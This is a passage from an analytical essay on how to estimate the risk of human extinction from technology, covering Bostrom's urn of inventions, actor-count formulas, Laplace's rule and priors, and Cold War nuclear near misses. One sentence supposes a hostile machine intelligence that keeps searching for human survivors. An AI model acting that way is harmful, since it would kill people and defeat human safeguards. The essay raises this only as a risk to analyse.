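In practice, people who can't tell how likely a disaster is arrive at a credence by imagining scenarios and judging how plausible they are. Pinker thinks this method is bound to exaggerate the risk, because people treat what they can easily picture as probable, and the more disasters they can picture, the higher they put the chance that one of them will happen. He also argues that social commentators gain a reputation for seriousness by sounding grave.

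As evidence, Pinker lists false alarms. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers would break down on 1 January 2000 because old software stored only the last two digits of the year. The world spent about 100 billion dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on the day, even in many countries and small businesses that hadn't prepared. Forecasts of mass starvation and exhausted natural resources were also wrong. Some false alarms did serious harm. Pinker blames fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

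Failed alarms are evidence about the people who raise them, and they should lower our confidence in the next vivid scenario. How much depends on why nothing happened. The warning about the year 2000 software bug looks like a plain mistake, since those who ignored it did just as well, and the bug was never a serious candidate for causing extinction. But Pinker also mentions the ozone hole and nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which are global problems that people dealt with after being warned. The absence of disaster in those cases hardly shows that the warnings were wrong. The list weakens the conclusion that risk is high more than it weakens the comparison with natural risk. A forecaster who habitually exaggerates by a factor of ten could say 10 percent when the truth was 1 percent, and 1 percent is still above the bound on natural risk.

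A related suspicion is that new dangers only seem worse because they are new. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, a *New York Times* report from September 2026, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." His example is that people drive far more often than they fly and think flying is more dangerous, although it isn't.

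Hammitt can say that with confidence because airlines and roads both have long accident records, which show where the fear is misplaced. When a technology has no record, the fear may be too great, but nobody can look up by how much. His principle also implies that people will worry too little about a danger they have grown used to, as may have happened with nuclear weapons. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust gut feelings about both old and new technologies, and to ask how a particular one might kill everybody.

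### Power, access and restraint

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief that Bostrom and Ord wrote with five colleagues, gives reasons that the 2013 passage leaves out. It argues that destructive power is growing, that more people will have access to it, and that the means of restraining them are weak.

Nuclear weapons are the main evidence that technology is growing more destructive. According to the brief, the first atomic bomb was a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs multiplied that by another thousand. Only six years passed between Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt and the destruction of Hiroshima. Natural selection limits how destructive a disease can be, but engineers might get around those limits. But this growth isn't automatic. Pinker points out that the world has cut its nuclear arsenals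 by 85 percent. A weapon a million times as powerful as a conventional bomb can destroy a city, but that is still far from killing everyone.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Like Joy, the institute's researchers expect the next technologies to spread more widely, because they won't depend on materials as rare as uranium-235 or plutonium-239. They similarly worry that a country could alter the climate on its own, and that small machines could make weapons outside factories. At least one of these forecasts was early. The most advanced of those machines, a home device that builds products atom by atom, still doesn't exist twelve years later.

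Restraint that protects against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, so each country gets only a small part of the benefit it pays for and has a reason to leave the expense to others. The costs of regulation fall on a few industries that can lobby against it, while the benefits are invisible when the rules work and are spread across many people. Many of those people haven't been born. For some dangers, one country that refuses to cooperate could undo everyone else's efforts.

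Deterrence sometimes works. Broad and Metz mention anthrax, which several hostile governments may possess. A government that used it would face retaliation, so each has a strong reason not to. But deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose and a location where it can be struck, so it is much less useful against a small group whose members expect to die anyway.

### The urn of inventions

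In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it is drawn. It has drawn many so far, none of them black, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because he sees no sign that people chose carefully. But missing a black ball is lucky only if the urn contains one, and whether it does is the point in question.

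Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and it later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would struggle to persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government might close every physics department, but the banned students would wonder why, and some of them would work it out. Foreign scientists would discover it independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might try to confiscate all the glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under constant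 surveillance without electricity.

The world avoided this because bombs are physically hard to make, and no policy could have made them so. The story shows that the usual methods of control would probably fail if a future invention were as easy to make and as destructive as the one it describes, but it doesn't show that there will be such an invention.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries have no reliable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation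 even if doing so greatly harmed them.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is a weaker claim about extinction than it may sound. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion deaths, which leaves nearly seven billion survivors. He chose this threshold because he wants to know what would justify drastic political change, and a disaster well short of extinction might do so. He also defines a version for existential catastrophe but sets it aside. The hypothesis says only "at some point", which could be in 2060 or in the year 5000, so someone could accept it and still think this century fairly safe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

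He distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few individuals or small groups bring it about.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower kept missiles on submarines that the other couldn't find, so neither could attack without suffering a reply. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have struck first out of fear that the other would.
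- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** Very many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who would have agreed to use it set off a disaster by accident. The name comes from a far-fetched scenario in which a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

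Only the first of these depends on wide access. Two governments would be enough for a safe first strike, and a single laboratory could cause the accident. Critics who doubt that terrorists will ever be able to end the world have therefore answered only part of the argument. The remedies also differ, since a police force that could watch every citizen would not stop its own government from launching missiles.

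For easy nukes, the risk depends only weakly on the size of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people today, but he estimates that halving that number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. One would be enough if each could kill everyone, while thousands might be necessary if each could kill a million people. If every tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain the necessary number, halving the residual helps only when that number lies between the new total and the old one, a gap that covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range. If the uncertainty spans three to six such ranges, the risk falls by 10 to 5 percent.

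Bostrom acknowledges that the urn metaphor is misleading in some respects. People often have some idea of what an invention will do before they make it, as if the balls had different textures. One invention can also lead to others, and many people are inventing at once. The danger of a ball also depends on what came before it. If a cheap, quick vaccine for any new virus already existed, a technique for designing viruses might be grey rather than black. Bostrom therefore wants people to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He thinks that halting technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never fulfil its potential.

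His general remedy is much stronger policing within states and much stronger government above the level of states. In one illustration, everyone wears a device that continuously uploads sound and video for computers to check, at a cost of perhaps 140 dollars per person per year. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because, in his view, they are already well known. One drawback bears directly on survival in the wider sense. If the wrong people gained control of such a system and nobody could remove them, the result might be a permanent dystopia.

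### Many small chances

Suppose humanity makes 100 powerful inventions this century, each with a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction. The total risk is then about 9.5 percent, the same as from a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for a hundred years, even though no single invention looks especially dangerous.

This calculation assumes that learning how one invention turned out wouldn't change the odds for the rest, but the inventions may not be independent in this way. If all 100 exploited the same possible weakness in human biology, they would all be deadly or all be harmless, depending on whether it existed, and the total risk would be 0.1 percent. If at most one of them could be deadly, the total would be 10 percent. A 0.1 percent chance per invention is therefore consistent with any total between 0.1 and 10 percent. That chance could only apply to some unusually dangerous kind of invention,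 not to inventions in general, since people have made many thousands of them and are still here.

A second example concerns access. Imagine 1,000 people or groups, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing extinction. Over a century one of them has a chance of about 0.1 percent, so 999 in 1,000 such actors would never do it. But together they have 100,000 yearly opportunities, and the chance that none of these ends in extinction is

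0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37

which makes the risk about 63 percent.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, works out the general case. Let *E* be the number of actors able to end civilisation, and *P* the chance per year that any one of them does so, whether from malice, madness or a mistake. Then

chance of surviving *y* years = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

and civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 0.7 / (*EP*) years. For the 1,000 actors above, that is 70 years. Sotos puts *E* at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, civilisation would need each leader's annual chance to be no more than about 1 in 2,900.

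For biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million authors' names, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. He worries that a few discoveries might quickly raise *E* to 10,000, though he doesn't suggest that these people could end civilisation now. If each of those 10,000 people had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of using the ability, the chance of disaster would be 1 percent within ten years and about 9.5 percent within a century.

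The authors' names are a weak guide to *E*, because Sotos counts only actors who could both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and someone can publish five papers without being able to do either. There is no evidence for *P*. Sotos chose 1 in 10 million as an illustration, and the answer changes in proportion. If the 1,000 actors in the earlier example each had a chance of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, their combined risk over a century would fall from 63 percent to 1 percent. His calculation is also about when a civilisation loses the ability to send signals between the stars. He accepts that it could be applied to extinction instead, but *P* would have to be much smaller.

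The formula also assumes that the actors are independent and that *E* and *P* stay constant. Sotos says that survival becomes less likely if *P* varies around an average, so his figures are a best case. This is right when some actors are known to be more dangerous than others, but wrong when the uncertainty affects all of them at once. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 2 in 100,000 for every actor or zero for every actor. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the risk for the century falls from 63 percent to about 43 percent, because there is no danger in one of the two cases.

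The risk changes even more if the rates vary over time. If the number of actors starts at 1,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, the risk for the century rises from 63 percent to about 96 percent. If the number stays at 1,000 but someone develops a complete defence after ten years, the risk falls to 9.5 percent. Sotos doubts that a defence would come so easily, since each new attack may need a new remedy, and people would have to detect the attack, make billions of doses and distribute them before it spread. He may be right about biology today, but a forecast for a whole century depends heavily on whether defences keep up with attacks, which the formula can't predict.

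The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, uses similar reasoning against Pinker's evidence that violence has declined. Schneier accepts the decline, but says it describes the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. A falling average need not change that person much. However, if *P* halves for everyone, including the worst, the number of actors can double without raising the risk. Schneier fears that destructive power is growing exponentially while behaviour improves more slowly, so that the first trend may overtake the second. This worry is reasonable, but he hasn't established it, because he gives no measurements of the growth in destructive power.

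### The difficulty of killing everyone

All these calculations take the chance of *causing extinction* as given, but causing extinction is much harder than launching a terrible attack. Humans' wide geographic range and varied diet, which help them survive natural dangers, help here too. Anthrax, for example, doesn't spread readily from one person to another. Broad and Metz repeat a claim that one gallon of it, "suitably distributed", could end human life, but that would mean getting a dose to each of more than eight billion people.

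*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides extinction into three stages. A catastrophe has to start, reach a global scale, and then reach everyone. People can try to stop it at each stage: by preventing it, by responding before it spreads across the world, and by making sure that some of them survive. The chance of extinction is the chance that a catastrophe starts, multiplied by the chance that it then becomes global, multiplied by the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

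In the example of 1,000 actors, suppose that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of starting an attack, and that only one attack in 1,000 would get through both remaining stages. The risk of extinction over the century is then about 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent if every attack succeeds. At 0.1 percent, it is no longer clear that these actors pose a greater risk than nature does.

An earlier model, by Cooper in 2013, shows how much depends on the last stage. As Sotos describes it, Cooper gave each of ten billion people a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That implies about 1,000 attacks in the first year. Yet the model's average time to extinction, which Cooper defined as a population below 4,000, was 8,000 years. Presumably each attack also kills potential attackers, so attacks become rare once few people are left, and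 the survivors have time to multiply.

The three stages protect humanity better against some technologies than others. Fallout and disease can reach people in hiding, but they don't target the last survivors. A deliberate attacker could target the defences themselves, and a hostile machine intelligence, if anyone built one capable enough, might keep searching for survivors. That kind of danger would raise the chance of failure at all three stages together, so multiplying three small probabilities taken from ordinary disasters would be a mistake.

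The difficulty of killing everyone also protects us less against a permanent collapse than against extinction. But if Bostrom is right that survivors would eventually rebuild, most of the disasters his vulnerable world hypothesis covers would be neither extinctions nor existential catastrophes, however many people they killed.

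## What can be inferred about an event that has never happened?

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and humans are not extinct. This short record is strong evidence against a very high annual risk. If technology had carried a 10 percent chance of ending the species in every year since 1945, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 5,000. But few people would have proposed a rate that high, and the record is much less useful for choosing between lower rates. An annual risk of 1 in 100 means a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century, while 1 in 10,000 means a 1 percent chance. The chance of surviving 81 years is 44 percent at the higher of these rates and 99 percent at the lower, so the record favours the lower rate by little more than 2 to 1.

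### Zero events in 81 years

Medical researchers have a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that the drug may still cause it, and recommends the "rule of three". If there are no cases among *n* patients, where *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*. With 300 patients, the limit is 1 percent. If the true risk were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and if the risk were higher, that chance would be lower.

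The rule of three, a common statistical standard, puts the upper limit for extinction caused by technology at 3/81, or 3.7 percent per year, based on the 81 years since 1945. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of extinction within a century would be 98 percent. By this standard, the years since 1945 can't exclude even near-certain extinction by 2126. For natural dangers, 200,000 years of human survival put the limit at 1 in 67,000 per year, or 0.15 percent per century.

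The 3.7 percent is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it applies to anything that hasn't happened since 1945, however unlikely. Drug regulators require companies to use the rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, although it can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

People often estimate the chance of such an event with the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has not happened in any of *N* trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at 1/(*N* + 2).

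The rule follows from a uniform prior, which treats every possible annual chance *p*, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. On that prior, the chance of surviving *N* years in a row is the average of (1 − *p*)^*N* over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*N* + 1). The chance of surviving *N* + *t* years is 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). Dividing the chance for the longer period by the chance for the shorter one gives

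chance of surviving *t* more years after *N* safe ones = (*N* + 1) / (*N* + *t* + 1)

With *N* at 81, the chance of extinction is 1 in 83 for the next year and 100/182, or 55 percent, for the next hundred years. If the annual chance stayed at 1 in 83, the figure for the century would be 70 percent. The 55 percent figure is lower because each further safe year would be new evidence of safety.

Most of the 55 percent comes from the pessimism of the uniform prior. In 1945, that prior implied a 50 percent chance of extinction in the first year and a 1 in 82 chance that humanity would last until now. Nobody had grounds for that much pessimism. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the same objection about nuclear war. In 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war at 50 percent.

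### The choice of prior

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule follows from an assumption of ignorance but can't justify that assumption. Statisticians also disagree about which prior best represents ignorance. Many use the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight than the uniform prior to chances near 0 and near 100 percent.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), both belong to a family called beta distributions. The average chance under Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each safe year adds 1 to *b*, so a prior with a large *b* works as if humanity had already survived many years before the record began. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely from the outset might choose Beta(1, 10,000), which has an average of about 1 in 10,000 per year.

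| Prior | Risk over the next 100 years, after 81 safe years | Risk over the next 100 years, after 200,000 safe years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 55% | 0.050% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 33% | 0.025% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 10,000) | 1% | 0.048% |

The highest of the three answers is at most twice the lowest after 200,000 years without the event, but 56 times the lowest after 81 years. People who start with very different estimates need a long record before they roughly agree. Eight decades of nuclear weapons have barely lowered the sceptic's estimate of the risk over a century, from 0.990 percent in 1945 to 0.982 percent now.

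None of the figures for the short record is worth adopting as an estimate. The 55 percent comes from an absurd starting point. The 1 percent looks more sensible only because somebody chose the number 10,000, and the calculation returned that choice almost unchanged. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, note that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting advice when the event has never occurred, and that using them to be cautious may backfire. They recommend priors that include whatever else people know.

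For nuclear war, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests using outside knowledge of how often all-out wars have broken out between the two most powerful countries. If that history implied a 1 in 50 chance of nuclear war in the first year after 1949, the chance for next year would now be about 0.8 percent, compared with 1.3 percent from the plain rule. The two answers are fairly close because the record is now longer than the 50 years built into the prior. For extinction, it is much less obvious where a similar history could come from.

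### Years, inventions and weapons

Even with an agreed prior, the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48 percent. Their estimates differ, despite the same evidence, because a uniform prior on the chance per decade isn't the same as a uniform prior on the chance per year.

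Sevilla and Erdil replace the rule with a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After *T* years without the event, its chance in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). For technology since 1945 this gives 100/181, again 55 percent, so the choice of unit matters little here. They warn that their formula still performs badly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect the event to be a long way off.

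The starting date matters much more. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) apply Laplace's rule to natural extinction and get a risk of at most about 1 percent for the next century. They count the last 100 centuries, over which nature has changed little. Counting from the first *Homo sapiens* instead makes the estimate twenty times lower. The rule gives absurd results for new technologies. For an invention that appeared ten years ago, it puts the chance of extinction within a century at 90 percent, based only on the invention's age.

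The answer changes again if we count something other than years. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a new method for designing viruses will end humanity. If people have made a million inventions (an illustrative number) and none has caused extinction, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in a million. But most of those inventions, like the zip fastener, posed no such danger. Nuclear weapons may be the only earlier invention able to kill billions of people. If we count only them, there has been one trial and no extinctions, and the rule gives 1 in 3.

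This is the reference-class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used for comparison with a new one, and the new virus method belongs to many such sets. Inventions able to kill billions are clearly the more relevant comparison, but nuclear weapons are the only case, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The 1 in 3 becomes 1 in 4 under the Jeffreys prior and about 1 in 10,000 under the sceptical prior. Nuclear weapons may not even count as a completed trial, since they still exist and could be used.

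The 1 in a million estimate is no more reliable. If the next century brings another million inventions, the same rule gives a 50 percent chance that at least one of them causes extinction. This figure still depends on a uniform prior, now applied to the risk per invention.

### Breaking the event into steps

Human extinction has never happened, but some of the events that could lead to it have. Analysts therefore estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the steps before it, as in the three-stage model of extinction. They can use historical evidence for the early steps and need judgement only for the rest.

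*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains why simply counting past nuclear wars is not a sound way to estimate the chance of another. By the paper's definition, there had been one nuclear war in 72 years, the Second World War, which suggests a rate of 1 in 72 per year. But only one country had the bomb in 1945 and nobody could retaliate, so that war is weak evidence about the chance of another. The danger also rises and falls with political tension.

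In 2008, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman published a model that follows a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 through four steps.

| Step | Hellman's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start such a crisis | 0.06 per year | Three cases in about 50 years |
| The event grows into a crisis | 0.33 | One case in three |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |
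| The conflict becomes a full-scale nuclear war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |

The product lies between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 per year. Half the steps have historical evidence, but not much. Multiplying 0.06 by 0.33 gives one major crisis every 50 years, which is what happened. Baum and colleagues add that with slightly different luck there might have been one starting event or five, so Hellman should have used ranges for these steps too.

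Another model, published by Barrett and two coauthors in 2013, deals with war by mistake. It starts with a false alarm and estimates the chance that each of a series of American military conferences passes the alarm up, until the president has to decide whether to launch. The model separates alarms during a crisis from alarms in calm periods, because officers are more likely to believe an attack is real when they already expect one. It also separates technical faults from a terrorist's nuclear explosion that a government mistakes for an attack by its rival.

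Baum and colleagues combine such routes into a model with 14 scenarios, but they don't calculate a total. They say a total would require considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. Their caution mostly concerns the later steps, where the main evidence is wars that didn't happen.

### How close were the near misses?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer in charge of the warning centre, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no hard evidence, but the system was new and he thought it illogical for the United States to attack with only five missiles. The satellite's sensors had been reacting to sunlight. In 1979, a computer tape made for an exercise had led American analysts to think that a massive Soviet attack had begun.

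In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) uses such incidents to estimate the risk of nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War. He weights each mishap by how easily leaders might have believed it was an attack, giving the most weight to those that left them fifteen minutes or less to decide. The weights add up to 100 units of risk. Before looking at the outcomes, he assumes that each unit has a 10 percent chance of leading someone to mistake a mishap for an attack. He then counts only one mistake across the 100 units, the Petrov incident, which lowers his estimate to 1.4 percent per unit. After allowing for the chance that a mistake leads to war, he puts the overall risk at 34.9 percent.

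When Lundgren removes the Petrov incident, the estimated risk falls from 34.9 percent to 14.6 percent, so this one incident accounts for more than half of the estimate. Lundgren counts it as a failure because the Soviet command had set up an error-prone system and Petrov contradicted that system without technical grounds. Someone else could reasonably count it as a success for human judgement, since Petrov correctly reported that the alarm was false.

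Historians and analysts disagree in the same way about other nuclear incidents. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and judged them to range from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have almost always been careful. Chatham House, a research institute in London, read declassified documents and testimony and concluded that the world has been lucky. In its account, individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying instructions.

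If all we know about near misses is how they ended, a longer list of them doesn't imply a greater danger. The dataset that Baum and colleagues compiled has 60 entries, one of them the Second World War, so 59 incidents ended without a nuclear war. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/59, or about 5 percent per incident. With 59 incidents in 72 years, that comes to 4.2 percent per year, the same limit the rule gives for 72 years without counting incidents. The count doesn't change the yearly limit because a longer list means more opportunities for war, but also that each was probably less likely to lead to one.

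So many incidents have passed without starting a war that there is a limit to how dangerous they can have been. Alan Phillips, a radiologist and anti-nuclear campaigner whose list Lundgren uses, speculated that each of about forty mishaps had a 1 percent, or even a 10 percent, chance of starting a war. At 10 percent, the chance of avoiding war in all forty would have been about 1.5 percent. At 1 percent, it would have been 67 percent, which is much easier to believe.

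We can learn more from near misses than from a count of peaceful years only if we know how close each one came to disaster. In 1962, American ships attacked a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and only the refusal of another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented its launch. In others, the captain never came close to launching it.

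The political scientist Andrew Bennett replies to the doubts about near misses that many incidents are still secret, so the real number is presumably higher than the lists show. He argues that a fuller list would help to set a lower bound on the risk. That is true only if the new cases come with enough detail to show which safeguards failed, because a hundred more alarms that officers dismissed within a minute would be reassuring.

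### Kennedy's odds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the crisis of 1962 to compare nuclear extinction with their bound on natural extinction. They quote President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war were "somewhere between one out of three and even", and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction by blocking sunlight. At the lower end of Kennedy's range, the risk for that year was

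1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1/3,000

This is more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk (1 in 14,000 per year) and more than 250 times their tightest (1 in 870,000). They use it to indicate how large man-made risks might be.

This argument is weak, partly because it relies on Kennedy's number. According to Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Kennedy was giving his adviser Theodore Sorensen the odds of the Soviets going to war. Such a war need not have become nuclear. Others involved in the crisis disagreed with Kennedy. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at up to 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. With Bundy's figure, the chance of extinction becomes 1 in 100,000, which is below the cautious bound and slightly below the softer one of 1 in 87,000.

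Neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew everything about the crisis. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) stresses that the Americans didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes, and that those who wanted to invade Cuba didn't know Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons. He puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war in such a crisis at more than 10 percent. Scouras is less sure that the new facts should change the estimates, because Kennedy and Bundy might already have allowed for unpleasant surprises.

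The peaceful outcome is also evidence about the risk. Lundgren gives Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates equal weight, which puts the risk at 21.3 percent, then lowers it to 11.5 percent because no major military attack took place. Other Cold War crises also passed without nuclear war, which lowers the estimate to 7.5 percent. Multiplying this by a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war would cause extinction gives about 1 in 13,000, close to the cautious bound.

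A more serious problem is that 1962 was probably the most dangerous year of the nuclear age, while the bound on natural extinction is an average over 200,000 years. If all the nuclear risk since 1945 had come from the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's lower odds would give an average extinction risk of 1 in 243,000 per year. Adding the danger from other years raises this average, but not necessarily above the bound. At a constant 1 percent chance of nuclear war per year, the extinction risk would be 1 in 100,000 per year. At that rate of war, the risk would exceed the cautious bound only if at least 7 in 1,000 nuclear wars ended in extinction.

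The 1 in 1,000 chance that a nuclear war would cause human extinction is a supposition rather than a measured frequency. Scouras thinks the true value is essentially zero, because there is "simply no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth. He describes how one feared mechanism after another, from worldwide fallout to the loss of the ozone layer, came to look less deadly. The current fear is nuclear winter, which he says few scientists seem to regard as an extinction threat. But someone who mostly agrees with him could still arrive at 1 in 1,000, by being 90 percent sure that he is right and putting the chance at 1 percent if he is wrong.

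So Kennedy's odds make it plausible, but don't establish, that nuclear war is a greater extinction risk than nature. The bounds on natural risk are upper limits, and the true natural rate may well be under 1 in 870,000. A nuclear risk of 1 in 100,000 would then be more than eight times as high.

### Can guesses be multiplied?

Multiplying estimates for a series of steps can make guesswork look like measurement. In Hellman's 2008 model, the estimates for the two guessed steps each span a factor of five, so their product spans a factor of 25. Adding more guessed steps widens the range further, and anyone who wants a small answer can get one by adding plausible-looking steps.

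The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose that in an average crisis the chance of a first nuclear strike is 10 percent, and so is the chance that a strike leads to full-scale war. Multiplying gives 1 percent. But if one leader in ten would do both and the other nine would do neither, the right answer is 10 percent. The second step should then have a probability of 100 percent, because any leader who launched the first weapon would also go on to full-scale war. Baum and colleagues make the related point that crises make false alarms more frequent and officers more likely to believe them.

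A chain also covers only the routes its author thought of. Hellman's 2008 model leaves out war by false alarm, and Lundgren leaves out a surprise attack in peacetime and an unauthorised launch. If the steps are estimated well, the chain therefore gives a minimum for the total risk, but overestimating individual steps could make the result too high.

In practice the method hasn't produced agreement. Scouras compares published estimates of nuclear risk and finds that they differ widely. For example, one quantitative study of nuclear terrorism gave a 29 percent chance within ten years, while another gave a chance of less than 1 in a million per attempt. These measure different things, but both could be right only if terrorists made an enormous number of attempts. Scouras also notes that unaided judgements tend to be either 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that intuition can't make fine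 distinctions here.

Hellman answers that even a crude estimate, good to within a factor of ten or a hundred, can be useful. If nuclear deterrence had a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each year, people could live with the risk. If the chance were 1 percent per year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in a lifetime of 85 years. A crude estimate is enough to tell these two cases apart.

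His own estimate for the decades before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is about 1 percent per year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He reaches it by ruling out rates ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10 percent per year, the chance of going sixty years without a major nuclear war would have been only 1 in 400. At 0.1 percent, the expected survival time under present policies would be 1,000 years, and he thinks it imprudent to count on surviving the ten to twenty major crises that would occur in that time.

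The argument against 10 percent is sound, but the argument against 0.1 percent is weaker. One crisis every sixty years, with a 10 percent chance of war each time, comes to about 0.17 percent per year, which is much closer to 0.1 percent than to 1 percent. Hellman says "greater than 10%", and war could start in other ways, but to get 1 percent from major crises alone, each would need a 60 percent chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. Even Kennedy's odds, applied to full-scale war, would give only 0.6 to 0.8 percent. Lundgren estimates 1.3 percent per year for the Cold War, slightly higher than Hellman's estimate, but his figure depends heavily on how he classifies the Petrov incident.

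Hellman's reply works for the question he asks, because an annual risk of nuclear war anywhere between 0.1 and 1 percent is enough to justify trying to reduce it. It works less well for extinction. If a nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The tightest bound on natural risk falls within that tenfold range, so whether the man-made risk is clearly greater depends on where in the range it lies.

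Writing out the steps is still useful when the total probability is so uncertain, because it shows which steps people disagree about and where a remedy would help. Longer warning times would reduce the chance that leaders act on a false alarm, whatever that chance is now. Food reserves could reduce the chance that a nuclear winter kills everyone, though they wouldn't make war less likely. But nuclear war suits the method unusually well because there are eight decades of crises and alarms to study. For a technology that nobody has built yet, even the probability of the first step would be a guess.

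## Can a dangerous technology be tested before it is used?

Engineers can learn how often a machine fails by running many copies until some break. But as Bostrom argued in 2002, trial and error is useless when nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it. By the rule of three, physicists would need about 3 million safe runs to show, by trials alone, that an experiment has less than a 1 in a million chance of destroying the Earth each time they run it. If the risk were in fact 1 in a million per run, 3 million runs would have a 95 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The same is true at any level of risk, because ruling out a danger takes enough trials to make the disaster very likely if the danger is real.

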